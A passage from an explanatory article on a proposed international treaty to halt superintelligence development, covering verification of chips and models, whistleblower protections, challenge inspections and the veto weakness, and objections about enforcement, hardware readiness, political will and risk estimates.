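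A simpler idea is to connect chips with slow cables that allow inference but would make conventional training impractical. Reinforcement learning needs less communication than conventional training, because the chips that generate answers mainly have to receive new weights. At 25 gigabits a second, the draft's threshold for networked machines, sending a copy of V3 at one byte per weight would take less than four minutes. The cables would have to be much slower than that to rule out training like R1's.

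Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models could not obviously advance AI research just by running, so inspectors could largely leave inference alone. That judgement now looks doubtful, because a year later Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development. By the draft's reasoning, models that can substantially automate AI development require controls on inference too.

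Tests of finished models would reveal a gain regardless of whether it came from better data, a new algorithm or something else, as long as the developer submitted the model and the testers gave it enough running time. The treaty's technical body could test any model trained under the rules and lower the limits if the results were worrying. However, a secret model would escape testing, and Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities.

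Whistleblowers could reveal both secret models and forbidden research. The treaty would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and would offer informants and their families asylum. It wouldn't pay them, partly because governments might see that as bribing citizens to defect. Informants might not come forward, especially in a military laboratory in an authoritarian state, but the risk that someone would report a large secret project would make it harder to staff.

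A credible tip could lead to a challenge inspection, in which a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 a year. But the governing council has to approve each inspection unanimously, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. A veto would look suspicious, and the other side could still rely on its own intelligence services. Even so, the veto is a serious weakness in an agreement meant for rivals that don't trust each other.

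### Objections and the proponents' answers

The research rules would harm science and be hard to enforce fairly. The boundary between general and specific research is unclear, since a method that helps a model discover drugs may also make it better at programming. Scher and colleagues answer that the ban should be as narrow as possible, with officials who can clarify it case by case. They cite as precedents nuclear secrecy and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous genetic experiments. Neither precedent involved a field with so many commercial uses, and the Asilomar rules were voluntary.

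Much of the hardware needed for reliable verification doesn't exist yet. According to Ansari, the tools most important to a treaty, such as tamper-resistant counters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. Developing the counters could take between 18 months and four years, and deploying them widely could take another four years. In the meantime, Scher and colleagues would use inspectors and cameras, and would switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify, which would protect the treaty but at a high economic cost.

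States may refuse inspections, especially of military sites. Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, and that leaders might do so again if they feared a catastrophe. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, treaty members could use cyberattacks or military strikes to stop a project, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. The treaty would thus retain sabotage as a last resort, and its inspections would provide some of the evidence that the 2025 deterrence proposal lacks.

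There is little sign of the political will that such a treaty would need. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the American government opposed international AI rules and that President Trump had called existential risk from AI a "hoax". The European Union backed a call by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety, but such a body would be much weaker than a ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments won't adopt their treaty soon and propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

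Many people also reject the premise that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. They argue that even a 10% risk of extinction would justify a halt, and that a halt would also reduce risks from misuse, mass unemployment and war. They respond to the charge that monitoring researchers and chips could help authoritarian governments by arguing that an unrestricted race could leave superintelligence in the hands of ten people or fewer. Someone who thinks the danger is remote will still see large and certain losses from a halt, including whatever better AI would have done for medicine and science.
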